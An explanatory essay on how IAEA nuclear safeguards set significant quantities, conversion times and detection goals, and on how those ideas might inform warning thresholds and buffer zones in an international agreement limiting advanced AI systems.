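# Nuclear safeguards detection goals as a model for AI warning thresholds

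## What nuclear safeguards try to detect, and why time matters

Nuclear safeguards are the inspections, measurements and bookkeeping checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that states keep their promises about the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The IAEA plans much of its inspection work around two quantities: how much nuclear material a state would need for an explosive, and how long the state would take to turn that material into weapon components. If inspectors visit often enough, they should notice missing material before a state can make it into a bomb. An international agreement that prohibited certain artificial intelligence (AI) systems would need similar advance warning, so nuclear safeguards are of some interest as a model.

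### Who accepts safeguards, and what they can do

Most safeguards rest on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Each party without nuclear weapons agrees not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Five parties (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) count as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The treaty does not oblige them to accept safeguards, but each has offered civil facilities that the IAEA may choose to safeguard. Larrimore's *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective* counts 174 states with NPT safeguards agreements, and three other countries where safeguards cover only particular plants or supplies. About a hundred of the 174 have so little nuclear activity that they started with a reduced set of procedures.

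According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), safeguards are meant to assure other states that a government is keeping its commitments and to deter the government from breaking them "through the risk of early detection". The IAEA concedes in the same entry that absolute assurance is impossible.

Inspectors can measure, compare and report, but they cannot physically prevent a state from diverting nuclear material. According to the 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary, the state that holds the material is responsible for protecting it against thieves and saboteurs. That protection does not help when the state itself is diverting the material, because the guards work for the state. The IAEA's Board of Governors can take the inspectors' findings to the United Nations Security Council. In the booklet *IAEA Safeguards: Aims, Limitations, Achievements*, the IAEA (1983) warned against expecting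 safeguards to assume "the full burden of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons". Other governments have to stop a determined state, and they need time to act after a warning.

According to the same booklet, nuclear material suits safeguards because it is easy to detect and measure accurately, unlike poison gases or bacteria. In the early years it was also scarce, expensive and confined to a few countries, so inspectors could follow its spread from the beginning.

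### The materials

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium, usually below 5 percent uranium-235. The IAEA calls uranium with 20 percent or more highly enriched uranium (HEU).

Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium absorbs neutrons, a process called irradiation. Used reactor fuel, known as spent fuel, is intensely radioactive. Spent fuel from an ordinary power reactor contains roughly one percent plutonium, according to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. A state that wants the plutonium must first reprocess the fuel, which means separating the plutonium from the rest.

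The IAEA sorts these materials by how far they are from a weapon, which roughly orders them by the time needed to make one. Direct-use material, which includes HEU and plutonium, can be used in a weapon without further enrichment or irradiation. Indirect-use material, such as natural or low-enriched uranium, must first be enriched or irradiated. The plutonium in spent fuel counts as direct-use because it needs neither step, but reprocessing the fuel takes time, so the IAEA plans separately for irradiated direct-use material.

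### An objective that needed numbers

In 1971 the IAEA's Board approved INFCIRC/153, a model text for the safeguards agreements that the NPT requires. Paragraph 28 sets the technical aim as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful activities to nuclear weapons, other explosive devices or "purposes unknown". A second aim is to deter such diversion "by the risk of early detection".

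Because of the words "purposes unknown", inspectors do not have to show that a government is building a bomb, only that material has left peaceful use and that nobody can account for it. The words "timely" and "significant" are too vague to plan inspections around. A few grams missing from a laboratory are hardly significant, and a plant that handles tonnes can never account for its material to the gram. It is also unclear what detection has to be in time for. Inspectors need a figure for both terms to decide whether to visit a store every week or every year.

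INFCIRC/153 contains no such figures. The task of finding them went to the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of technical experts that advises the IAEA. Cochran recounts that SAGSI worked on the problem for several years and found four terms, some of them only implicit in the objective, that called for a number. The four parameters are these:

- The significant quantity is roughly how much nuclear material it takes before one can no longer rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive from it.
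- The detection time is the longest time that may pass between the diversion of a given amount and its discovery.
- The detection probability is the chance that inspectors discover a diversion that has really happened.
- The false alarm probability is the chance that they report one when nothing is missing.

The two probabilities are needed because measurement is imperfect. By Cochran's figures, the gap between recorded and measured material at reprocessing plants is roughly 0.5 to 1 percent of the fuel throughput, even without wrongdoing. Inspectors therefore have to choose how large a gap should raise an alarm, and a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed losses. Suppose the error in a plant's measured balance is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one unit. If inspectors raise the alarm at any gap above two units, they will raise a false alarm in about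 2.3 percent of balances with no real loss, and will catch a loss of four units about 97.7 percent of the time. If they move the threshold to three units, false alarms fall to about 0.1 percent, but the chance of catching the same loss falls to 84 percent. A smaller loss is harder to catch, and even with the two-unit threshold, a loss of two units escapes notice half the time. A detection probability therefore means little without a specified amount of material, which the significant quantity provides.

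The IAEA bases how quickly it aims to detect a diversion on the conversion time, which is the estimated time needed to turn a given form of nuclear material into the metal components of a nuclear explosive. In the standard case, the detection time should roughly match the conversion time. Larrimore, who worked on safeguards at the IAEA from 1985, describes the principal goal as "early warning" to the Board, so that governments have time to act. On that reading, detection is timely only if inspectors find the diversion before the components exist and governments can still do something about it. SAGSI's parameters address only the first condition.

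SAGSI sent its numerical estimates to the IAEA's Director of Safeguards in 1977. It described them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and judging how well they had gone, and the IAEA accepted them as such, not as requirements. The estimated amount for HEU is 25 kilograms. Conversion times range from days to about a year, and the matching detection intervals range from a month to a year. Larrimore reports that the timeliness goals based on SAGSI's advice stayed in place for some 40 years, apart from one relaxation for spent fuel.

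Safeguards detection goals fit declared material best, because inspectors have records to check. States may also hold material or run plants that they have never declared, and the IAEA has put much more effort into finding these since the discovery of Iraq's clandestine weapon programme in 1991. Larrimore reasonably asks on what basis anyone could set a timeliness goal for that search. The same question would apply to secret AI training runs.

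### The danger signal of 1946

The idea that an alarm should leave time for a response is older than the IAEA. In December 1945, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy. To prepare the American position, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, with David Lilienthal as chairman. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, said that any adequate plan must provide, among other things, "unambiguous and reliable danger signals" when a nation takes steps that may lead to atomic warfare. The signals "must flash early enough to leave time adequate" for other nations to act, alone or together.

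The consultants unanimously rejected their starting idea, in which nations would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check that they did not. Civil and military nuclear work share most of their steps, so an inspector would have to judge what a lawful plant was really for, and a single enrichment plant of the period would have needed about 300 inspectors. Barnard and colleagues proposed instead that an international authority own the uranium mines and run every plant that makes material usable in bombs. A mine in national hands would then be illegal whatever its owner intended, so opening one would be a warning sign in itself, or "a 'red light' without more".

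*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also estimated how long the warning would last. If a nation seized the international plants on its soil, the seizure would itself be the danger signal, and "a year or more" would pass before the nation had enough weapons to matter in a war. This 1946 estimate is the time to build a militarily important arsenal, which is much longer than the time to make the components of a first device, the stage the IAEA's later conversion times measure.

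Within weeks, twelve scientists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, added a caveat to the estimate. Part of the plan relied on "denaturing", which meant mixing bomb material with another isotope so that it remained useful in reactors but not readily usable in weapons. In a statement that the State Department (1946) released on 9 April, the scientists estimated that it would take one to three years to build plants to reverse denaturing and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. If such plants already existed, it would take only some months. Without reasonable assurance that none existed, they wrote, it would be unwise to count on "as much as a year". The IAEA later went further. If it has not ruled out undeclared activities in a state, it assumes that all the facilities for the last steps are already in place.

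Knowledge also shortens the interval. In the letter accompanying the 1946 report, Acheson's committee estimated that the first American disclosures might bring a nation five years away from atomic weapons up to a year closer, even though they would cover only what other governments needed to judge the proposals. The consultants thought no reliable estimate was possible. They also expected the boundary between safe and dangerous activities to move as the technology changed, writing that "it will not stay fixed". These points are perhaps the easiest in the report to apply to AI.

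The plan failed at the United Nations, where the American statesman Bernard Baruch had presented a version of it, but its more modest elements survived. The United States wrote the right to examine plant designs, demand reports and carry out inspections into its agreements with the countries it supplied, and these rights then passed into the IAEA's Statute. The IAEA was therefore meant to provide an early signal without the international ownership that was supposed to make the signal unmistakable. A national enrichment plant under safeguards is legal, so the alarm has to come from something subtler, often a gap in the accounts. SAGSI's probabilities apply to detecting such signals.

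### The same problem with AI models

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) draws lessons from the nuclear control proposals of 1944 to 1946 for controlling other powerful technologies.

The core of a modern AI model is its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In training, the developer runs the model on huge numbers of examples and adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs improve. Post-training is further training after this first long run, for instance on selected answers or on tasks whose results a computer can check, and it can make an existing model considerably more capable. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can continue training where the last developer stopped.

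Training computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. The measure counts the total operations performed, not the number per second. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second would perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a hundred days.

Suppose governments agree on a red line, meaning a level of AI capability, or a kind of AI system, that nobody may build. If scrutiny began only at the red line, inspectors would discover a violation only after the prohibited model existed. The agreement would also need a warning threshold, a lower level at which a model is still permitted but scrutiny or duties begin. The range between the two is the buffer zone. Its width might be expressed in FLOP or as a difference in test scores, but the useful measure for an inspector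 is time. The AI conversion time is the time a capable actor would need to get from a model at the warning threshold to one beyond the red line, by training a new model or upgrading the one it has.

The analogy is imperfect because a state that diverts plutonium violates its agreement before conversion begins, giving inspectors something to detect during the conversion, whereas a developer can reach the warning threshold without violating anything. The developer's first step towards the red line may also look like any other training run. A similar difficulty led the consultants of 1946 to give up on inspection alone.

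It is unclear whether anyone can estimate the AI conversion time well enough to build an agreement on it. Negotiators would need the estimate to decide how far below the red line to set the warning threshold, and how often inspectors should check models between the two. The estimate would also have to stay accurate for long enough to make an agreement worth negotiating, even as chips and training methods improve and even though some actors may have undeclared capacity. If the estimate were only a few weeks, governments would have to be able to act within that time.

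## The significant quantity: how much material matters

For each kind of nuclear material, the IAEA sets a fixed amount, the significant quantity (SQ), as the size of loss that inspectors should plan to detect. In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA defines an SQ as an approximate amount, one "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The current values are as follows:

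| Material | Category | One SQ |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium (with less than 80% plutonium-238) | Direct-use | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | Direct-use | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | Direct-use | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | Indirect-use | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 t of natural or 20 t of depleted uranium |
| Thorium | Indirect-use | 20 t of thorium |

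Uranium-233 forms when thorium absorbs neutrons in a reactor. Depleted uranium is the uranium left after an enrichment plant removes part of the uranium-235. The IAEA counts plutonium by its total weight but enriched uranium only by the uranium-235 in it, so the weight of uranium in one SQ depends on the enrichment. One SQ is about 28 kg of uranium at 90 percent enrichment and 1,500 kg at 5 percent, which is roughly the upper end for ordinary reactor fuel.

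Only the nuclear-weapon states know from experience how much material a weapon takes. The IAEA relied instead on a 1967 United Nations report, according to the safeguards textbook *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019). As a matter of policy, the IAEA chose the amount needed for a state's first weapon, because the NPT forbids even one.

### What the number does not mean

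The IAEA warns against confusing an SQ with a critical mass, which is the amount of material that can just sustain a chain reaction. SQ figures include an allowance for the material that a state would unavoidably lose in conversion and manufacturing.

A significant quantity (SQ) is the amount of nuclear material at which the IAEA can no longer rule out a weapon. For plutonium, that amount is 8 kg, but 7 kg would not necessarily be harmless. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, objects to describing an SQ as the minimum for a weapon, or as roughly the amount needed to build one. Rosenthal and colleagues report that specialists generally accept that a state could make a weapon from less than one SQ.

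Moore's distinction is correct, but it does not help the IAEA much. If a state could make a weapon from half an SQ, nobody can exclude the possibility at that amount, so the definition seems to require the lower figure. The present values fit the definition only if one reads "approximate" loosely.

A state also may not divert 7 kg of plutonium just because the SQ is 8 kg, since its safeguards agreement covers all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The IAEA's glossary has no legal status, as its foreword states. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the IAEA would not overlook a smaller diversion, and uses the SQ for planning, for example to decide how many items inspectors should measure. An abrupt diversion normally means taking a whole SQ in a single action, but the IAEA may also apply the term to a smaller amount that makes up a large fraction of the declared stock.

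In planning, the SQ determines what inspectors must be able to conclude about a facility. They must be satisfied that nobody has diverted one SQ or more during a material balance period, the time between two successive stocktakings, and that nobody has secretly used the facility to produce or separate direct-use material. The amount needs a period attached to it because a state can always steal more slowly. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), which the Office of Technology Assessment wrote for the US Congress, points out that if inspectors can detect the loss of a certain amount within a given time, a patient state might collect the same amount over a longer one, though the office still saw some value in making the state wait.

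### The step at 20 percent

Enrichment is continuous, but the table of SQs divides uranium into two classes at 20 percent. At 19.75 percent enrichment, 100 kg of uranium contains 19.75 kg of uranium-235, which is 0.26 SQ because one SQ in the lower class is 75 kg. At 20 percent, the same weight of uranium contains 20 kg of uranium-235, which is 0.8 SQ because one SQ in the higher class is 25 kg. The uranium-235 has increased by a little over 1 percent, while the number of SQs has tripled. The material has also moved from indirect-use to direct-use, so the IAEA aims to detect its diversion within a month instead of a year.

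Nothing physical happens to uranium at 20 percent that would explain such a jump. INFCIRC/153 itself contains a measure without one, the effective kilogram, which limits how much routine inspection a facility may receive. For uranium enriched to at least 1 percent, the number of effective kilograms is the weight of the uranium multiplied by the square of its enrichment. The two measures compare as follows for 100 kg of uranium:

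| Enrichment | Uranium-235 | Significant quantities | Effective kilograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 kg | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 19.75% | 19.75 kg | 0.26 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 20 kg | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 90 kg | 3.6 | 81 |

Uranium just below the line and uranium just above it count almost the same in effective kilograms. Per kilogram, the measure also weights 90 percent enriched uranium about 20 times as heavily as 20 percent enriched uranium, compared with 4.5 times for the SQ. Squaring the enrichment is a convention too, and the comparison does not prove that it tracks the danger better. It does show that negotiators were able to write a smooth measure into an agreement.

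With a sharp line, a government can easily tell which side its fuel falls on, and an inspector does not have to argue about degrees of danger. But everyone then has a reason to stop just short of the line, and material just short of it may get less attention than it deserves. A single FLOP limit on AI training would create the same incentive.

### Reactor fuel just below the line

Many developers of new reactors, including small modular ones, want to use fuel that is more enriched than the fuel in today's commercial reactors. This high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) contains between 10 and 20 percent uranium-235. For safeguards purposes it is indirect-use material, like natural uranium. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, argued in June 2024 that reactors designed for HALEU have raised little concern about proliferation because the fuel is below the 20 percent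 enrichment threshold.

That month, Scott Kemp, Edwin Lyman and three colleagues published an article in *Science* about the fuel's weapons potential. They asked Congress to order a new review of the risks and suggested restricting reactor fuel to 10 or 12 percent. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, replied in September that they had announced the result of the review before anyone had carried it out. It also thought the United States would be unwise to redefine HALEU on its own. A limit of 12 percent would in effect create a buffer by keeping fuel well below the 20 percent line, instead of a quarter of a percentage point below it.

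According to the US Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the articles on both sides of the exchange all recommended that it assess the risk. *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), reports that the agency's head, Jill Hruby, announced in January 2025 that it was "finalizing plans" to commission a study from the National Academies. (One of the *Science* authors co-founded IPFM.) Hruby named four risk factors: the type of reactor, and the enrichment, quantity and form of the fuel. An SQ reflects only the quantity and, crudely, the enrichment.

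*Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (Lyman, 2025) notes that most planned reactors that do not use ordinary water as a coolant would need hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes of the fuel. Ten tonnes enriched to 19.75 percent contain 1,975 kg of uranium-235, which is 26 SQ at the present value of 75 kg but would be 79 SQ if the IAEA applied the value for highly enriched uranium. The paper concerns a separate threshold for Category I, the class of material that needs the strictest protection against theft. Such a threshold would require tighter security for the fuel without changing how the IAEA counts it.

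In November 2025, Lyman described a newly declassified, almost fifty-year-old document in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In it, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission commented on a State Department cable about uranium with a high fissile content and IAEA safeguards. American officials were therefore discussing this range of enrichment at about the time the IAEA adopted its values. Lyman thought the document showed an urgent need for an international review of small modular reactors that use HALEU.

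Meanwhile, the United States has been helping to supply the fuel. NNSA's newsletter *DNN Sentinel* (July 2026) describes how the agency dilutes surplus highly enriched uranium to HALEU for industry and helps companies design safeguards into their products. Dilution makes the material harder to misuse, but counting in SQs exaggerates the change. A batch containing 25 kg of uranium-235 counts as one SQ before dilution and about a third of an SQ afterwards, though it still contains all 25 kg.

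### Are the values too high?

Critics have also attacked the values above the line. A 1995 paper from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, called them "technically indefensible". Thomas Cochran, who later wrote the account of SAGSI's work, co-wrote the paper. Al Jazeera's *Iran nuclear deal* reported in May 2021 that Cochran had wanted to divide the plutonium value by eight, to 1 kg, and the value for highly enriched uranium by slightly less than eight, and that he still held that view. He argued that weapon makers had learned since the Second World War to manage with less material, and that much of this knowledge had reached the unclassified literature.

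The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a non-profit in Washington, called the values "dangerously obsolete" in 2021, during talks on reviving the nuclear agreement with Iran. Its director, Henry Sokolski, recommended cutting them by more than half and inspecting at least twice as often. He acknowledged that more inspections would be expensive and several states already resented the current number.

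The US government has given the critics some support. The Department of Energy has declassified the statement that 4 kg of plutonium or uranium-233 is hypothetically enough for one explosive device, which is half the IAEA's figure. Moore calls this the "DOE SQ" and attributes the difference to the department's assumptions about the adversary. The Office of Technology Assessment cautioned against simply replacing 8 kg with 4 kg, because an SQ allows for material lost in processing. But it added that a state could recover much of that material, which suggests that the allowance explains only part of the gap. As of 1995, the department had made no comparable statement about uranium-235, so the case for lowering the uranium values had less official backing.

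Much of the disagreement is about which state the values should fit. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the Natural Resources Defense Council derived its lowest figures for states with high technical capability. The IAEA applies the same values everywhere because its members insist that it not discriminate between them. A common value will be too low for some states or too high for others, and the IAEA's other assumptions suggest that it should err on the cautious, low side. When it estimates conversion times, for instance, it assumes that a state has already built its processing plants and finished every non-nuclear part of the weapon. It seems inconsistent to assume this much preparation and also assume that the state needs as much material as the weapon builders of the 1940s.

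When Al Jazeera asked the IAEA why it had left the values unchanged for more than four decades, its spokesman, Fredrik Dahl, answered that its present methods allow it to detect the diversion of less than one SQ in time. He was referring to the methods available under the standard NPT safeguards agreement and, where a state has accepted one, an additional protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and wider access. Sokolski pointed out that Iran had not acceded to its protocol. Dahl's answer also covers only what inspectors are able to find, whereas the SQ governs what they plan to find. Outsiders can hardly check his claim, because the IAEA keeps the details of its inspections confidential.

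An alternative to lowering every value is to lower some and raise others. Moore cites a 2016 review by Goddard, Solodov and Fedchenko, who concluded that the present values could leave some materials under-regulated while imposing disproportionately tight accounting on others. Correcting both problems might make safeguards more effective and save money.

Cost is a large part of why the values have not changed. The Office of Technology Assessment named the cost of extra inspections as a major cause of American reluctance to press for lower SQs. It also doubted that lowering them would be the best use of new funds, because this would mostly add work at declared sites in the states with the largest nuclear programmes. In 1995 about 46 percent of the safeguards budget went to Germany, Japan and Canada, which most observers thought unlikely to cheat. The office thought it was probably more important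 to make sure that states had no undeclared plants. This is a better defence of the present values than any claim that they are accurate, but it holds only while the extra money would do more good elsewhere.

### Would a smaller quantity mean more visits?

Moore argues that if the IAEA lowered the SQ for plutonium from 8 kg to 4 kg, inspections "would be required to be about twice as often", which would raise costs. Moore adds that because the IAEA is chronically short of money, any change to the values becomes a political issue among its members.

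The IAEA's own definitions do not support the doubling. Its inspection goal for a facility has a quantity component and a timeliness component. The quantity component determines what inspectors must check to rule out the loss of one SQ. The timeliness component determines the periodic checks, and the IAEA derives its timely detection requirements from the conversion time. That time depends on the form of the material, such as metal, oxide or spent fuel, and not on whether a state has taken 4 kg or 8 kg. Halving the SQ for plutonium would therefore not change the one-month goal for fresh plutonium.

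The IAEA assumes that a state may take a whole SQ at once, and asks how soon afterwards inspectors should notice. Moore describes the aim differently, as inspecting often enough that a state cannot divert an SQ between two visits. Moore's reasoning would be valid if inspectors timed their visits by how fast a state could accumulate material. A state that could remove 1 kg a week would then need eight weeks to collect the present SQ and four weeks to collect one of 4 kg, so inspectors would have to visit twice as often for the smaller amount.

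Inspections would nevertheless increase at some sites. A store with 6 kg of plutonium holds less than one SQ today, so nobody could abruptly divert a full SQ from it. If the SQ were 4 kg, somebody could, and the one-month goal would become relevant. For this reason, the Office of Technology Assessment expected more frequent inspections at several small facilities in states that do not yet have one SQ under the present definition. The number of inspections at such a site could much more than double.

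INFCIRC/153 would limit the effect of a lower significant quantity (SQ) at the smallest plutonium stores. It allows only one routine inspection a year at a facility with less than five effective kilograms, and for plutonium an effective kilogram is a kilogram. If the SQ were below 4.5 kg, a store with 4.5 kg would contain more than one SQ, but inspectors could still make only one routine visit a year.

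At most other sites, the extra cost would come from the work done during each visit. Where inspectors check a small sample of many similar items, halving the loss they want to detect roughly doubles the number of items they have to measure. Moore's factor of two therefore estimates the increase in measurement work better than the increase in travel.

At plants that handle material in bulk, as powders or solutions, more measuring may not be enough. A reprocessing plant that takes in 100 tonnes of spent fuel a year handles about one tonne of plutonium. By Cochran's figures, the discrepancy in its accounts would typically be 0.5 to 1 percent, or 5 to 10 kg, which is about one SQ. The Office of Technology Assessment similarly found that conventional accounting did not appear able to detect the loss of one bomb's worth a year with high confidence at plants much larger than this. With an SQ of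 4 kg, the same arithmetic would lower the limit on plant size to about 50 tonnes a year. The IAEA would then have to rely on newer techniques, such as near-continuous accounting of material flows, and the office warned that even these might not be sufficient. Cameras, seals and checks of the plant's design would still make a diversion harder, but their contribution is hard to express in kilograms.

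## Conversion time: how long the last steps would take

How soon a state could use diverted material depends mainly on the form of the material. In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA estimates the conversion times as follows:

| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium (HEU) or uranium-233 as metal | 7–10 days |
| The same materials in pure compounds, unirradiated mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks |
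| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below the 20% line, including natural uranium; thorium | 3–12 months |

All the estimates end at finished metal components, so they differ in how many stages remain, and the longest is about 50 times the shortest. Metal only needs manufacturing. A compound must first be converted to metal, and irradiated fuel needs reprocessing before that. Low-enriched uranium needs enrichment or irradiation, and thorium needs irradiation. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), estimating these times meant identifying the processing steps and assessing how long each would take.

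The IAEA's conversion times are rough, given as "order of" days, weeks or months. No single factor determines the range of one to three weeks, but pure compounds tend to be near the lower end and mixtures and scrap near the upper end.

The figures have hardly changed since the IAEA's advisory group, SAGSI, estimated them in the 1970s. A table in the IAEA's Bulletin from 1980 differs from the current one only for low-enriched uranium and thorium, where SAGSI's estimate was about one year. By 2001, the IAEA had changed that estimate to between three and twelve months. Enrichment plants were only beginning to come under safeguards in 1980, and the IAEA had no experience of safeguarding them, which may help explain why this estimate changed.

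Cochran considers the shortest estimate, 7 to 10 days, reasonable because he estimates that the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos made the last uranium components for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. One case from a programme with exceptional resources is weak evidence, but it is relevant because the estimate assumes a state that has everything ready. Cochran thinks three weeks, the upper end of the range for compounds, is longer than necessary.

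### The assumptions behind the estimates

The assumption that all the conversion and manufacturing facilities already exist probably matters most, because building a plant can take longer than using it. Cochran cites American studies estimating that even a small reprocessing plant would take several months to prepare, whereas the IAEA allows one to three months for the whole conversion of irradiated fuel.

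The IAEA also assumes that the state has tested its processes, for instance by making dummy components from substitute materials. A state that had not done so would probably lose time, and perhaps some of its material, to mistakes.

Conversion time ends when the metal components are finished, so assuming that the non-nuclear parts are already built and tested does not shorten it. Reaching that point is more serious if those parts are ready, because little more than assembly remains. A state without them could have finished metal components and still be a long way from a weapon.

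The estimates leave out the time to transport diverted material to the conversion facility, the time to assemble the device, and everything after that. According to Cochran, shipments of HEU from the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge to Los Alamos in 1945 typically took about two days. That would add between 20 and 30 percent to the IAEA's shortest estimate, which is for material that is already metal.

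The IAEA's 2001 glossary added the assumption that the state diverts material as part of a planned sequence of actions, chosen so that the state will probably succeed and runs little risk of discovery before it has at least one device. A government with such a plan would do the slow preparatory work before it touched any safeguarded material, which makes the other assumptions more plausible than they may first seem.

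Most of these choices make the estimate cautious, in that a real state would usually need longer to get a usable weapon. In 1980 the IAEA defined conversion time as the "minimum time" for the conversion. It has since dropped "minimum", though the word describes the idea well. But each estimate is a range, and an inspectorate that planned around the upper end would be too late if a state worked at the lower end.

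Conversion time is therefore a planning convention, not a forecast that a particular state could make components within ten days or intends to. The IAEA uses the same estimate for a given material whether a country has a large reprocessing industry or only a small research reactor.

### How detection time differs

The IAEA reported in 1980 that SAGSI had advised matching detection time to conversion time only "in order of magnitude". In 2001 the IAEA also accepted that detection times might be longer in a state where it had concluded that there was no undeclared nuclear material or activity. That conclusion makes it less likely that a secret plant is ready to convert the material, but it does not slow the work in a plant that exists. The 2001 glossary included the assumptions about readiness in its definition of detection time and applied them only where the IAEA had not reached this conclusion,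 while the 2022 edition includes them in conversion time and applies them without exception. The newer arrangement is clearer because it keeps the estimate for a material fixed while the inspectors' schedule can vary.

The 2022 edition also broadened detection time, which had covered only the discovery of a diversion. The IAEA now describes it as an estimate of the time available to detect a step on an acquisition path, a sequence of steps a state could take to obtain one significant quantity of weapon-usable metal. In one of its examples, a state diverts declared spent fuel, secretly reprocesses it in a declared facility, and converts the plutonium to metal at an undeclared location. Inspectors who miss the diversion may still discover the reprocessing, but they have less time. If the whole path took ten weeks and reprocessing began after two, they would have ten weeks to notice the missing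 fuel and eight to notice the reprocessing.

Breakout time, by contrast, starts when an actor decides to acquire the forbidden item, and depends on the actor's actual stocks and capacity.

### States with and without a plant

The IAEA's short estimate is the safer basis for planning inspections of the material, even for a state with no conversion plant, because a government that wanted to avoid discovery would build the plant before diverting the material. Suppose that such a state would need twelve months to build the plant and two months to convert the material. If it diverted the material first, the material would be missing for all fourteen months and inspectors would have plenty of time to notice, but if it built the plant first, the material would be missing for only the last two.

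The drawback is that the estimate does not count the year in which inspectors might discover the construction. The IAEA has sometimes allowed for the chance of discovery. Larrimore reports that the agency relaxed its goal for spent fuel at reactors because it assumed it would probably detect secret preparations for reprocessing.

A state that already has a secret plant fits the IAEA's assumptions much better, since they include such a plant. But they don't specify its size, and an enrichment plant with twice the capacity needs roughly half the time for the same work. The estimate of three to twelve months therefore depends on an unspecified capacity, and a state with a large enough secret plant might need less than three months. An estimate for AI would have the same problem with computing capacity.

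The starting enrichment also affects conversion time. Cochran quotes the safeguards specialist Marvin Miller, who pointed out that a secret enrichment plant could be significantly smaller if it started from low-enriched instead of natural uranium. The IAEA nevertheless gives the same range for natural uranium, ordinary reactor fuel and uranium at 19.75 percent, which may be one reason the range is so wide. At 20 percent, the estimate for an unirradiated compound drops from months to weeks. The significant quantity drops at the same threshold.

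The amount of material can also affect conversion time, although the IAEA's table bases its estimates only on the material's form. Cochran notes that if the IAEA substantially lowered the significant quantities, the conversion times might change considerably. The effect would presumably be largest for slow stages such as enrichment, where a plant of a given size takes less time to process less material.

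Conversion time is of little help if a state has both undeclared material and a secret plant. Such a state does not have to divert anything from its declared stocks, so inspectors have no diversion from which to start counting the time.

### Material that changes form

Nuclear facilities routinely change the form of their material, and the conversion time changes with it, even though nobody has broken a rule. Some examples, using the IAEA's current estimates:

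| Lawful operation | Conversion time before | Conversion time after |
|---|---|---|
| A power reactor irradiates low-enriched fuel | 3–12 months | 1–3 months for the plutonium in the fuel |
| A research reactor irradiates fuel made from an HEU compound | 1–3 weeks | 1–3 months |
| A reprocessing plant separates plutonium from spent fuel | 1–3 months | 1–3 weeks |
| A plant dilutes an HEU compound to below 20% | 1–3 weeks | 3–12 months |

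The IAEA deals with this by considering each form separately. In an example for a research reactor, the IAEA (2014) treats the diversion of fresh fuel, fuel in the core and spent fuel as three paths, and sets an objective for detecting each. This works as long as inspectors know what form the material is in and can keep up when it changes.

The boundaries between forms are not always clear. A note to the IAEA's 1980 table left the irradiation level for the "irradiated fuel" category to be chosen case by case. Cochran adds that the time since the fuel left the reactor also matters, because fuel normally has to cool before reprocessing. The present table does not distinguish fuel removed last week from fuel removed ten years ago.

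A state can also do the slow part of the work in a lawful plant. Cochran argues that if a state has a declared reprocessing plant of at least pilot scale, the conversion time for its spent fuel should be the same as for separated plutonium compounds, because the state could take plutonium from the plant's output without the IAEA noticing. The amount taken could fall within the plant's measurement error.

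This does not show that the estimate for spent fuel is wrong. A state that takes separated plutonium has diverted a plutonium compound, for which the IAEA already estimates one to three weeks. But Cochran is right that the longer estimate gives little reassurance about a state that can reprocess its spent fuel. The plutonium in that fuel may be one to three months from metal components today, and the state can legally separate it and shorten the time to one to three weeks.

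### One set of estimates for every state

The IAEA built these times into its Safeguards Criteria, the rules for what inspectors check at each type of facility, how often and how thoroughly. Larrimore, the project's technical secretary, recounts that work on the criteria began after Jon Jennekens took charge of the safeguards department in 1987 and saw a need for more consistency around the world. The rules are based on the premise that a state's ability to convert diverted material "cannot be ruled out, regardless of State-specific factors", as the IAEA puts it in its 2022 glossary.

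This is weaker than claiming that every state has the ability. It means inspectors do not need evidence of a secret plant before they plan for one. The premise is reasonable where plants are easy to hide, because failing to find one is then poor evidence that none exists. It also lets the IAEA apply demanding rules to every government without accusing any of them.

But a country with almost no nuclear industry is very unlikely to make finished components within ten days, and planning as if it could uses up inspectors' time. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, grants that the IAEA's timeliness goals are clear, but objects that they involve calculations about hundreds of very low-risk facilities. The IAEA does not have the resources to meet the goals at every one.

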